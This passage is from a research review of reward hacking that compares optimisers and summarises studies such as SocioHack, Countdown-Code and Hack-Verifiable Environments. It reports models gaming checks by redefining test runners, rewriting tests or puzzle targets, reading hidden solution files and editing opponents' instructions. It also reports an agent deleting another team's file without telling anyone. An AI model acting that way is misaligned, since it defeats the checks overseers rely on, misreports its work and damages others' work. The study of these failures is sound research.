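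KL divergence grows much faster under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it grew roughly with the square of the number of reinforcement learning steps when there was no KL penalty. For a given KL divergence, best-of-n gained more at first, but it also began to overoptimise at a lower divergence. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two scores and later peaked at a higher gold score.

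Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare how much different methods have optimised. A policy can change in ways that raise the divergence without affecting either score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially. Matching the evolution strategy and GRPO on KL divergence in the short-answers experiment would therefore test whether the evolution strategy avoided nonsense by changing its outputs less, but it would not show that the two methods had optimised by the same amount.

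A KL penalty did not improve the trade-off in these experiments. It let PPO reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but the gold score was no higher, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The short-answers experiment was probably an easier case for the penalty, which only had to break a tie.

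Enlarging the proxy reward model from 3 million to 3 billion parameters reduced the damage under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, with $\beta$ shrinking smoothly as the model grew. The results suggest that selection and gradient-based search can exploit the same scorer to a similar extent once they reach similar scores. But best-of-n resembles a single generation of an evolutionary algorithm, with selection but no offspring, so the results do not show what happens when selection runs for many generations and each builds on the last.

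### More samples can help or harm

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best-of-n formula, which gives 5.9 nats at 1,000 samples, is an upper limit on the divergence and not its exact value. For example, if a model has two equally likely answers and one scores higher, best-of-n soon returns the higher-scoring answer nearly every time. Its divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, but the formula's value keeps rising as samples are added.

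The formula is nearly exact when the model rarely repeats an output among its $n$ samples. With 1,000 samples and no output more likely than one in a billion, the error is at most 0.002 nats. Long responses to open-ended requests, like those in Gao and colleagues' experiments, probably meet this condition, but one-word answers do not. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) therefore uses the formula only as an upper limit when it compares best-of-n with the ideal solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

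*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) explains why the true reward rises and then falls as $n$ grows. It compares best-of-n to an auction in which the winner overpays, because the highest of many estimates is usually too high. With a larger $n$, the winning output is more likely to be one that scored too high.

Under certain mathematical conditions, which include treating the scores as evenly spread, they prove that the true reward either moves in one direction as $n$ grows or turns exactly once. This allows four patterns:

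- it rises throughout
- it rises and then falls
- it falls and then rises
- it falls throughout

A comparison at a single budget cannot distinguish these patterns. If best-of-n has passed its peak at the chosen budget and another method has not reached its own, best-of-n will look worse, but a smaller budget might reverse the order. Khalaf and colleagues propose choosing the $n$ at which the true reward peaks, but this requires outputs whose true reward is known.

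In theory, selecting among a model's outputs can come close to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The ideal solution to that kind of training is the formula that Wahi's flexible method uses. Khalaf and colleagues approximate it by drawing a random number from a Poisson distribution, adding one, generating that many outputs and keeping the one that scores highest. When this method and the ideal solution have the same average score, their KL divergences differ by at most 0.007 nats. If training reached the ideal solution, gaming would therefore depend almost entirely on the scorer, the starting model and the strength of the penalty. However, real training may stop well short of that solution, and low reward variance slows a policy gradient without affecting best-of-n.

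An experiment by Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, held the search fixed and changed the scorer. They drew up to 512 answers from a language model with three billion parameters and let a reward model choose among them. They then added a penalty for unusual answers. A second network learned to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers, and its prediction error on a new answer served as a measure of how unusual that answer was. The table gives the percentage of chosen answers that were correct:

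| Test | Reward model: best result | Reward model: 512 samples | With penalty: best result | With penalty: 512 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

With the reward model alone, increasing the number of samples from the most accurate setting to 512 lowered accuracy by nearly eight percentage points on school mathematics and removed almost all of it on the puzzles. The penalty prevented most of the loss on mathematics and about half of the loss on the puzzles. Picking the most typical answer, without the reward model, did better still on the puzzles, with 22.1% correct at 512 samples. Yu and colleagues measured correctness and did not count exploits, so some of the losses may come from ordinary errors in the reward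 model. But the same number of samples from the same language model gave very different results under different scorers.

### Four ways to search for loopholes in rules

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* is the closest thing to a comparison of evolution and reinforcement learning at an equal budget for language models. It introduces SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. They fall into three groups:

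- 32 *historical* environments reconstruct real regulations as they stood before regulators closed known loopholes.
- 20 *synthetic* environments contain loopholes that the researchers planted, based on general weaknesses such as badly placed thresholds or measures that people can inflate.
- 20 *fictional* environments retell the synthetic ones in invented worlds, with the same rewards, constraints and effects of actions.

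In each environment, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model with 30 billion parameters, reads the rules and the scoring criteria and writes a plan. A second language model, the simulator, translates the plan into a list of allowed actions, works out their consequences and calculates a score. The planning model has no access to the list of actions or the rules that determine their effects. When a plan succeeds through a loophole, the system writes a patch that closes it and adds the patch to the rules for the next round.

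The prompt asks for a high-scoring plan and does not mention loopholes. The model almost never refused this request, though it often refused when the researchers explicitly asked it to find and use a loophole. So reluctance to suggest exploits, which may have limited GEPA, was probably less of an obstacle here.

The researchers gave each method a budget of 60 plans per environment:

| Method | How it uses the plans | Response to patches | Updates the model's weights |
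|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | ten rounds of six, with an update after each round | reads them and learns from the scores | yes |
| Evolutionary search | combines and rewrites high-scoring plans | selects plans by their scores under the patched rules | no |
| Iterated prompting | repeated attempts in several rounds | reads them | no |
| Best-of-n | all in a single pass | none | no |

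Reinforcement learning used a variant of GRPO. A plan that violated a rule or a patch received a reward of 0. A valid plan received 0.5, or 1 if it beat the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank within its group of six. The evolutionary search started from plans that best-of-n had produced and used the language model to combine and rewrite plans.

The main measure is *recall*, the share of known loopholes that at least one of a method's plans exploits. On the historical set, the known loopholes are those that regulators later closed. A language model judged whether plans matched known loopholes, and it agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. A method that used the same loophole in every plan would have a gaming rate of 100% but low recall.

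### Historical loopholes and planted ones

Reinforcement learning had the highest recall on the historical set but no lead on the others:

| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Best-of-n | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Iterated prompting | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |

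A different method leads on each of the three sets, but the leads are modest. Evolution leads on the synthetic set by less than half a percentage point. On the fictional set, best-of-n leads reinforcement learning by 8.5 points. That set has 20 environments, so finding every loophole in one more environment instead of none would raise the average by five points, and the lead is equivalent to fewer than two environments. On the historical set, reinforcement learning leads best-of-n by 7.5 points, or about two and a half environments out of 32.

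On the historical set, the first loophole-exploiting plan that each method found covered 44.37% of the known loopholes for reinforcement learning, 43.44% for evolution and 33.75% for best-of-n. Reinforcement learning was well ahead of evolution after the first ten such plans, and evolution gained little after that. An experiment that stopped at the first success would have found almost no difference between the two.

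The researchers attribute the change in ranking to the structure of the environments. Real regulations tend to have several loopholes, so a method that adapts can find another after a patch closes the first. Each planted environment has one main weakness, so further search gains less once a method has found it.

Memory could also explain why reinforcement learning led on the historical set. The real loopholes and the amendments that closed them are public, so the model may have been trained on text about them before the experiment. Reinforcement learning may then have made it more likely to use that information. This would fit Wu and colleagues' finding that such training mostly increases the frequency of answers the starting model can already give. The researchers created the fictional set partly to remove familiar cues, and on that set reinforcement learning did worse than both evolution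 and best-of-n.

The wording of an environment affected some methods far more than others. Retelling the synthetic environments as fiction raised recall by more than 16 points for best-of-n and by seven for evolution, but left it almost unchanged for reinforcement learning. The rewards and their loopholes had the same structure in both versions, so the change in wording altered the ranking of the methods.

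### Whether the plans would work

Reinforcement learning also had the highest *precision* on the historical set, meaning the share of a method's discovered strategies that match a known loophole. Its precision was 90.85%, compared with 84.34% for best-of-n, 79.32% for iterated prompting and 78.73% for evolution. A strategy that matches no known loophole may still exploit one that regulators never noticed. After the researchers removed near-duplicates, 12.8% of the strategies from reinforcement learning and 10.9% of those from evolution matched no known loophole.

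Evolution produced less realistic plans than reinforcement learning. On the historical set, a language model rated the feasibility of evolution's plans at 1.91 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 2.80 for reinforcement learning. Evolution's plans scored higher for severity, the harm they would do if they worked, but the researchers think invented details raised those scores. Repeatedly selecting and rewriting high-scoring plans may have favoured those that the simulator overrated, much as best-of-n favours answers that a reward model overrates.

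Iterated prompting had a feasibility score of 2.78, nearly the same as reinforcement learning, although it did not update the weights. Evolution's lower score therefore seems to come from combining and rewriting plans rather than from leaving the weights unchanged.

The plans from reinforcement learning do not seem to have succeeded merely by exploiting the simulator. When the researchers showed the planning model two plans for the same prompt, one that had scored points and one that had not, it picked the higher-scoring plan 53.7% of the time, little better than chance. Human annotators judged about 90% of the simulator's translations of plans into actions reasonable.

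### Penalties and sampling temperature

The researchers also kept reinforcement learning and changed the objective. They multiplied every penalty in the historical environments by a factor between 0 and 20 and left the rewards unchanged. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on recall, and the model still found most of the historical loopholes when penalties were multiplied by 20.

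This makes sense if a loophole avoids the penalised outcome altogether, because the penalty is then zero even after being multiplied by twenty. Changing the size of a penalty is therefore a weak test of whether the objective matters, since it can leave the loophole open. Closing the loophole would be a stronger test.

Changing the randomness of sampling had a somewhat larger effect. In three historical environments, covering securities trading, international tax and bankruptcy, the researchers varied the sampling temperature. Average recall changed as follows:

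| Temperature | Recall |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 |
| 1.0 (standard setting) | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.80 |

Less varied sampling found fewer loopholes, as one would expect if action noise helps a policy gradient discover them. The evidence is weak because the averages cover only three environments and the pattern does not hold in all of them. On the securities rule, recall was higher at a temperature of 0.5 than at the standard setting. KL penalties of five different strengths gave averages between 0.67 and 0.73, so differences of a few hundredths probably mean little. The drop to 0.57 is larger, but a low temperature still did not prevent the policy from finding more than half of these loopholes.

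### Equal plans, unequal methods

The four searches use different amounts of compute even when each has a budget of 60 plans. Evolution calls the language model once to combine two plans and again to rewrite the result, while best-of-n needs one call per plan. Reinforcement learning also has to compute gradients and update the weights.

The ranking could also change with a larger budget. The researchers extended reinforcement learning from 10 rounds to 100 in five historical environments. It kept finding new loopholes throughout, between 12 and 65 per environment, so sixty plans had not exhausted the search. They did not extend the runs of the other methods, so these results do not show whether reinforcement learning would keep its lead.

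Training on other environments can act as extra search. The researchers trained a model on the historical set and tested it on the planted loopholes at several points during training. At its best, its recall on both planted sets was more than 15 points higher than that of models trained directly on them. That recall would put reinforcement learning ahead of best-of-n on the fictional set, but the comparison no longer gives each method 60 plans, because the model had already trained on other rule systems and the figure comes from the best of several checkpoints.

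In one of the study's environments, which concerns social-media engagement, reinforcement learning scored 25 times as high as iterated prompting. Wahi warns against treating this as a general measure of how much more reinforcement learning exploits its objective. Points in different rule systems are not directly comparable, and the average differences in recall are far smaller.

The choice of model affected recall about as much as the choice of method. With the same reinforcement learning procedure, four other language models found 46% to 52% of the historical loopholes, compared with 61% for the main model. Evolution and best-of-n both found about 54% with the main model, more than reinforcement learning found with any of the other four models.

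SocioHack is hard to read as a test of evolution against gradients, mainly because reinforcement learning changed the model's weights while evolution changed only written plans. The two methods therefore differed both in how they searched and in what they could change, and the results cannot separate these effects.

Reinforcement learning and iterated prompting are more closely matched, because in both the same model read the growing list of patches. Reinforcement learning's recall was 18 points higher on the historical set, 5 on the synthetic set and 1 on the fictional set. This suggests that updating the weights helped with real regulations and made little difference elsewhere. The comparison does not show that a policy gradient was necessary, since an evolution strategy can also update the weights. A direct test would train the same weights with an evolution strategy and with GRPO, using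 the same 60 plans, patches and scores.

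## What changes when the method is fixed and the task, objective or model varies

Most experiments on reward hacking use one training method and vary something else, such as the reward, the difficulty of the problems or the starting model. They cannot compare optimisers, but they show how much the gaming rate can change while the optimiser stays the same.

### Nine flawed objectives in four simulated environments

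Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) conducted an early systematic study of this kind, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained policies on flawed objectives and tracked a true reward that the optimiser never received. They used four environments. In a road traffic simulation, the policy drove a few cars among many that behaved like human drivers. In a simulated COVID outbreak, it tightened or relaxed social distancing. In the Atari game Riverraid, it flew a plane over a river, and in the fourth environment it set insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.

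Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters in the policy network by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand, depending on the environment. The table shows whether larger networks earned less true reward:

| Environment and method | Flaw in the objective | Did true reward fall in larger networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic, PPO | too small a penalty for acceleration | no |
| Traffic, PPO | too small a penalty for changing lanes | yes, suddenly |
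| Traffic, PPO | average speed instead of journey time | yes, suddenly |
| Traffic, PPO | speed measured only near a merge | yes, suddenly |
| COVID, PPO | too little weight on health | no |
| COVID, PPO | no account of political cost | yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid, IMPALA | too little weight on smooth movement | no |
| Riverraid, IMPALA | a penalty for shooting | no |
| Insulin, SAC | health risk instead of cost | yes, gradually |

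Larger networks lost true reward under four of the six objectives used with PPO and kept it under the other two. The table cannot be used to compare PPO with SAC or IMPALA (a policy-gradient method that spreads its work over many processes), because each environment was used with only one method.

An exploit can depend on the size of the network, as it did when the objective was based on average speed. Smaller networks steered their car from a slip road onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road and never merged. Suppose there are 20 cars, and all of them average 18 metres per second if the last one merges. If it stays on the slip road, the other 19 travel at 20 metres per second, and the average over all 20 cars rises to 19 even though one car never arrives.

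Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour a phase transition. Whether an objective is hackable depends on the set of policies, and a larger network can express more of them, but it may also learn better. Either way, network size could determine the result of a comparison between optimisers, since both might look safe below the threshold and game the objective above it.

Other ways of strengthening the policy had similar effects. In the traffic simulator, the researchers rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. Finer steps left the score on the objective about the same but lowered the true reward. In the COVID simulator, more testing gave the policy better information, and the true reward fell slightly. In Riverraid, longer training on an objective that gave smooth movement too little weight first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Larger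 networks had not had this effect.

Some policies may have found an exploit even where the table has a "no". With the penalty for shooting, for example, larger networks generally flew better and scored more points, so the true reward rose. But some policies found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game carried on, which let them survive without shooting.

### Easier training problems

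Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, varied the training problems but kept the method, reward and starting model fixed. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, to write programs. An answer earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling. The exploit was to redefine the function that runs the tests so that a wrong program would pass.

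In one experiment, researchers trained a model on three problem sets of equal size, using ten random seeds for each. Before training, the model solved 20%, 38% and 49% of the problems in the three sets. A run counted as hacking if answers that used the exploit outnumbered correct ones, or if correct answers almost disappeared. Without any monitoring, all ten runs on the hardest set hacked, compared with six out of ten on the easiest. If difficulty made no difference, the chance that the four of these 20 runs that didn't hack would all be on the easiest set is about 4%.

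Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easiest set. To check whether easier problems only delay hacking, Wong and colleagues extended those runs from 400 steps to 800 and found only minor changes in hacking and performance.

The way GRPO weights answers may explain this. In this experiment, it sampled 16 answers to each problem and converted their rewards to z-scores. Suppose all 16 compile and exactly one uses the exploit. If the other 15 fail, the exploit gets a weight of about 3.9. If seven of them pass honestly, the exploit and the seven honest answers each get a weight of 1. If all 15 pass, every weight is zero. An exploit is therefore reinforced most strongly on problems the model cannot solve, and an easier training set contains fewer of those.

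### Learning rate, sampling and the order of problems

The 325 training runs behind *SimHack* used nearly the same reward and loophole, mostly with the same model or a smaller version of it. All used GRPO, with 33 combinations of model size, learning rate, number of sampled answers and order of problems. They show how much the onset of hacking (the first step at which half of the answers use the loophole) can vary within one method.

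Sampling more answers per problem could bring the onset forward. The standard setting was 16 problems per step with 16 answers each, or 256 answers. If each answer has a 0.1% chance of containing the exploit, the exploit appears in 23% of these steps. With 64 answers per problem, it appears in 64% of steps, but each step uses four times as much sampling. The onset can therefore come after fewer steps but more answers, so a comparison between optimisers could depend on which of the two it counts.

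The learning rate seems to have mattered a lot. The study tested how well five runs predict the median onset in five other runs of the same recipe. For the 4B model with a learning rate of 0.00003, less than half the standard value, the prediction error was zero in every comparison. *SimHack* records the last training step as the onset when a run never reaches the threshold, so the zeros probably mean that almost none of these runs reached it. Similarly, in the short-answers experiment, GRPO hacked only at its highest learning rate.

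Training on easy problems first led to earlier exploitation than many other orders did. This is compatible with the results of Wong and colleagues, who replaced hard problems with easy ones, whereas an easy-first order only postpones the hard ones. The hard problems are then concentrated late in training, when few correct answers compete with the exploit.

A good order could delay hacking considerably. The researchers built a simulator that contains no language model and tracks only how likely each problem is to receive a correct answer, a hack or some other failure. If $S_t$ holds these probabilities at step $t$ and $B_t$ the answers sampled at that step, the update in its basic form is

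$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means the simulator multiplies each probability by its own factor. The factors in $\alpha$ strengthen or weaken existing tendencies, while $\beta$ adds new ones, so a hack on one problem can make hacks on other problems more likely. The researchers fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to a few real runs and then simulated recipes they had not yet tried.

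They used the simulator to pick four promising orders and tested them in real training. With the same problems, reward and optimiser, hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders. This is close to a best case for the effect of order, because they designed the candidates to delay hacking.

Using ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the simulator predicted the median onset of hacking in the 4B model with an average error of 11.3%. Hacking therefore follows a similar course at these two sizes, once the simulator is given the larger model's initial behaviour. Because the simulator's update imitates GRPO, this result doesn't show whether hacking would follow the same course under an evolution strategy.

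Chance also had a large effect. When the researchers used five real runs to predict the median onset in five others with the same recipe, they were off by 23.5% on average, and by 44.5% for one recipe. A comparison of two optimisers with five runs each could easily show a gap of this size even if the optimisers did not differ.

### The same training from different starting models

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight starting models on a version of the Countdown number puzzle. The model receives two files, one with the numbers, the target and a space for the solution, and the other with the test. It has to return both files, so it can cheat by changing either one. An attempt counts as hacking if the returned test passes but the expression does not solve the original puzzle. The reward depended on whether the returned test passed, with a small part for correct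 formatting.

With GRPO alone, only two of the eight models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six improved at the puzzle itself. All eight could have used the exploit, and it would have earned each the same reward.

Khalifa and colleagues then took models that had not learned to hack and first trained them to imitate solutions written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept 15,599 solutions that passed the test. Unprompted, o4-mini had cheated in about 1.2% of these, or roughly 190. The models hardly hacked after this imitation stage, but the same GRPO training now had very different results:

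| Starting model | GRPO alone | Imitation, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | did not learn to hack | 96.3% of attempts |
| Qwen3-8B | did not learn to hack | above 80% at its peak |
| Qwen3-4B | did not learn to hack | below 20% |
| Llama3.2-3B | did not learn to hack | below 20% |
| Llama3.1-8B | did not learn to hack | near zero |

When the researchers removed the cheating solutions before the imitation stage, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate stayed near zero throughout GRPO, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. About 190 examples therefore changed the cheating rate by more than 90 percentage points, with the same optimiser, objective and environment. In the short-answers experiment, switching from GRPO to an evolution strategy removed nonsense from at most four of eight runs. The two results are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of attempts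 and the second a share of runs, but the effect of the examples is very large by either standard.

The contrast between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B is the clearest evidence that the starting model matters. The researchers trained both on the same examples, updating only a small set of added weights. Comparisons between large and small models are harder to interpret, because the researchers trained all the weights of the models with three or four billion parameters.

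The share of cheating examples seems to matter more than their number. In a further test, Khalifa and colleagues used sets of 2,000 solutions in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheating examples. Llama3.2-3B eventually hacked in about 80% of attempts at every level, even though the 5% set contained only 100 cheating examples. Its hacking rate had stayed below 20% with the earlier set of 15,599, which contained nearly twice as many.

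Imitation may also have made one model less likely to hack. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct hacked in about 60% of attempts when trained with GRPO alone, but levelled off at about 19% after imitating the set with 5% cheating. Perhaps the 1,900 honest solutions in that set made it better at the puzzle, so the exploit had less of an advantage over solving it honestly.

The starting point also determined which exploit the model used, even with the same optimiser and objective. After imitation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test so that it accepted anything. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained with GRPO alone, left the test intact and changed the puzzle. In one attempt, it had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It failed, changed the target to 175 and gave the expression 96 + 83 + 6 − 10.

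Khalifa and colleagues also changed the objective while keeping the optimiser and starting model fixed. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after imitation, the model that hacked in 96.3% of attempts, and reduced the reward for a hack from 1 to $1-p$, with $p$ set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The gaming rate ended below 20% at all three levels, and larger penalties reduced it more. This penalty applied to the exploit itself, whereas models could use a loophole to avoid the penalties in SocioHack.

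Even so, this penalty leaves some reason to cheat. A hack with the largest penalty still earns 0.25, which is less than an honest solution but more than a failed attempt, which earns nothing. The policy with the highest reward would therefore solve every puzzle it could and cheat on the rest. If it could solve 78%, it would cheat on the other 22%. A better optimiser might therefore keep using the exploit on puzzles it cannot solve.

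### Finished models in different settings

How often a language model games its task can change a great deal after training, when no optimiser is updating its weights. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave trained models text-based games and access to a file system containing planted opportunities to cheat. Software recorded each time a model used one, so the results did not depend on a judge's opinion.

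They first varied the difficulty of three games for five models, with ten attempts at each combination. In Wordle, a word-guessing game, they cut the number of guesses from six to two. In the Tower of Hanoi, they raised the number of disks from three to seven, and in a sliding-tile puzzle they shuffled the board more. The models could read a file containing the solution or exploit a bug in the game's code. For most models and games, the gaming rate rose steadily with difficulty. This agrees with the training results of Wong and colleagues, but the cause must be different, because nothing reinforced the exploit during these games.

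Making the exploit harder to find reduced its use. In Wordle, Roth and colleagues tested six levels of concealment for the solution file. At the easiest level, the prompt told the model where the file was. At the next, the model had to find it among other files in its home directory. Two models, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, read the file in every trial at the easiest level and in none at any other. Some of those reads may reflect curiosity rather than cheating, since opening the file counted as a hack and the prompt had drawn attention to it.

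Telling the models to avoid hacks and unintended behaviour lowered the rate for all five, but not to zero in every case. Threatening to replace a model that lost had little effect.

Roth and colleagues then tested 12 models on 21 games with four kinds of exploit. Two of these applied only to games with an opponent, where a model could read the opponent's instructions or insert text into them. The table gives the share of trials, each a series of three games, in which the model cheated at least once:

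| Model | Read the solution | Exploit a bug | Read opponent's instructions | Edit opponent's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% |
| Average of all 12 models | 12.7% | 34.8% | 17.5% | 3.8% |

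Of all 12 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited bugs least often and edited the opponent's instructions most often, by a wide margin. The ranking of models therefore depends on the kind of exploit, much as the ranking of search methods changed between SocioHack's sets of environments.

In a standard analysis of variance on the 48 rates from all 12 models, the kind of exploit accounts for about 39% of the variation, the model for 14% and the particular combination of the two for 47%. The 47% includes chance, which is probably only a small part of it because most rates come from between 25 and 55 trials. A model's average rate is therefore a poor guide to what it will do with a particular exploit. These percentages are rough estimates and apply only to this set of exploits and models. The model's share would be larger in a set with more similar exploits.

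Other agents can change a model's behaviour too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that seldom cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% cheated if the teammate's work had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The effect carried over to new problems with no previous submissions to copy, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record.

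### Different models on the same 25 scenarios

A December 2026 comparison by the security company Gray Swan is strong evidence against the simplest form of a view these results could suggest, that the environment largely decides how often a system cheats. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test in which 20 models carry out ordinary tasks as agents, and reports the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

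In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The deletion completed the task by a narrow measure but damaged the other team's work.

On the same scenarios, gaming rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's models also differed widely from one another, with Gemini 4 Neon cheating in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Chance could explain the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which cheated in 1.1% of runs, but not the gap between the lowest and highest rates.

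The difference is a *trained-model effect*, a difference in gaming rate between finished systems on the same test. An *optimiser effect* is the part that remains when only the optimiser differs. Let $G(e,m)$ be the gaming rate of model $m$ on test $e$. The trained-model effect between models A and B is

$$G(e,m_A)-G(e,m_B)$$

A trained model is the product of an optimiser $o$, a starting model $s$, training data $d$ and an objective $r$, which can be written $m(o,s,d,r)$. The effect of replacing optimiser $o_1$ with $o_2$ is then

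$$G\bigl(e,m(o_1,s,d,r)\bigr)-G\bigl(e,m(o_2,s,d,r)\bigr)$$

Gray Swan measured the first kind of difference. Measuring the second, the optimiser's effect, requires two models that share a starting point, data and objective. Models from different companies share none of these, and their safety training also differs, which changes both the data and the objective. The tracker cannot be used to infer even whether an optimiser raises or lowers the gaming rate. If one company's optimiser lowered its model's rate by 10 percentage points while its training data raised the rate by 70, the model's rate would still be 60 points higher than that of a model trained with neither.

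A gap as large as Gray Swan's can arise without any difference in optimiser. In *Countdown-Code*, models trained with GRPO on the same objective hacked in anywhere from almost none to 96.3% of attempts, depending on the starting model and its earlier training. There is therefore no need to assume that the optimiser contributed to the differences between commercial models, though it may have.

The tracker is also consistent with a more careful version of the claim that the environment decides, in which habits from earlier training matter too. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them, so the habits that models bring to the test were acquired elsewhere. Khalifa and colleagues found that such habits can transfer. Before they trained it, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 3% of the solutions that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.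 After imitation and GRPO on the number puzzle, it cheated in 38%. With the largest penalty for hacking the puzzle, it cheated in 15%. A flaw in the training objective, or a penalty that partly corrects it, can therefore change how often a model games tests it has never seen, and some of the differences between Gray Swan's 20 models may have arisen this way.
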